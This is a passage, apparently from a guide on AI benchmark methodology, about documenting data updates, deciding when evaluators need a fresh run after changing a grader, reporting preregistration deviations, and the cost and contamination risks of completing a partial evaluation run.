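A dated note can replace a version number, as it does for METR's time horizons. In July 2025, OpenAI added a note to its o3 announcement saying it had updated the data and results for another coding benchmark, SWE-Lancer. The update fixed several problems with the results and removed the need for an internet connection during the test, so scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable.

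Evaluators need a fresh run when they decided on a change after seeing results and their main conclusion depends on that change. For example, if they replaced the grader after learning that a favoured model had come second, they should first score the same answers with both graders. If the ranking stays the same, publishing both sets of scores may be enough. If the ranking changes, they can register the new grader and collect new answers, preferably to prompts they haven't used.

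Willroth and Atherton advise researchers who already know their results to report a deviation in the table rather than update the registration. Researchers should register any additional study separately and state that they already knew the first results. Updating a registration is useful before the results are known, and Goos, in *Multi-Stage Registration*, proposes making such updates a normal part of research. The evaluators of the invented benchmark could have registered their cuts to prompts and repetitions on 6 May, four days before they saw any scores.

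Sometimes the evaluators only need to finish the original run. Running the missing 120 prompts three times on six models would take 2,160 more answers, a quarter of the 8,640 they already have. If those cost $6,000, the rest would cost about $1,500. Since the release already specifies the prompts, the evaluators would have little room to influence the result. They should still publish the partial score, because a team that finishes the run only when the first score disappoints is selecting its results.

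Finishing the run later works only if the exact model is still available and the test still measures the same ability. Running OpenAI's 23 missing tasks on a new model would complete the set of 500, but that model might have seen the solutions in training.
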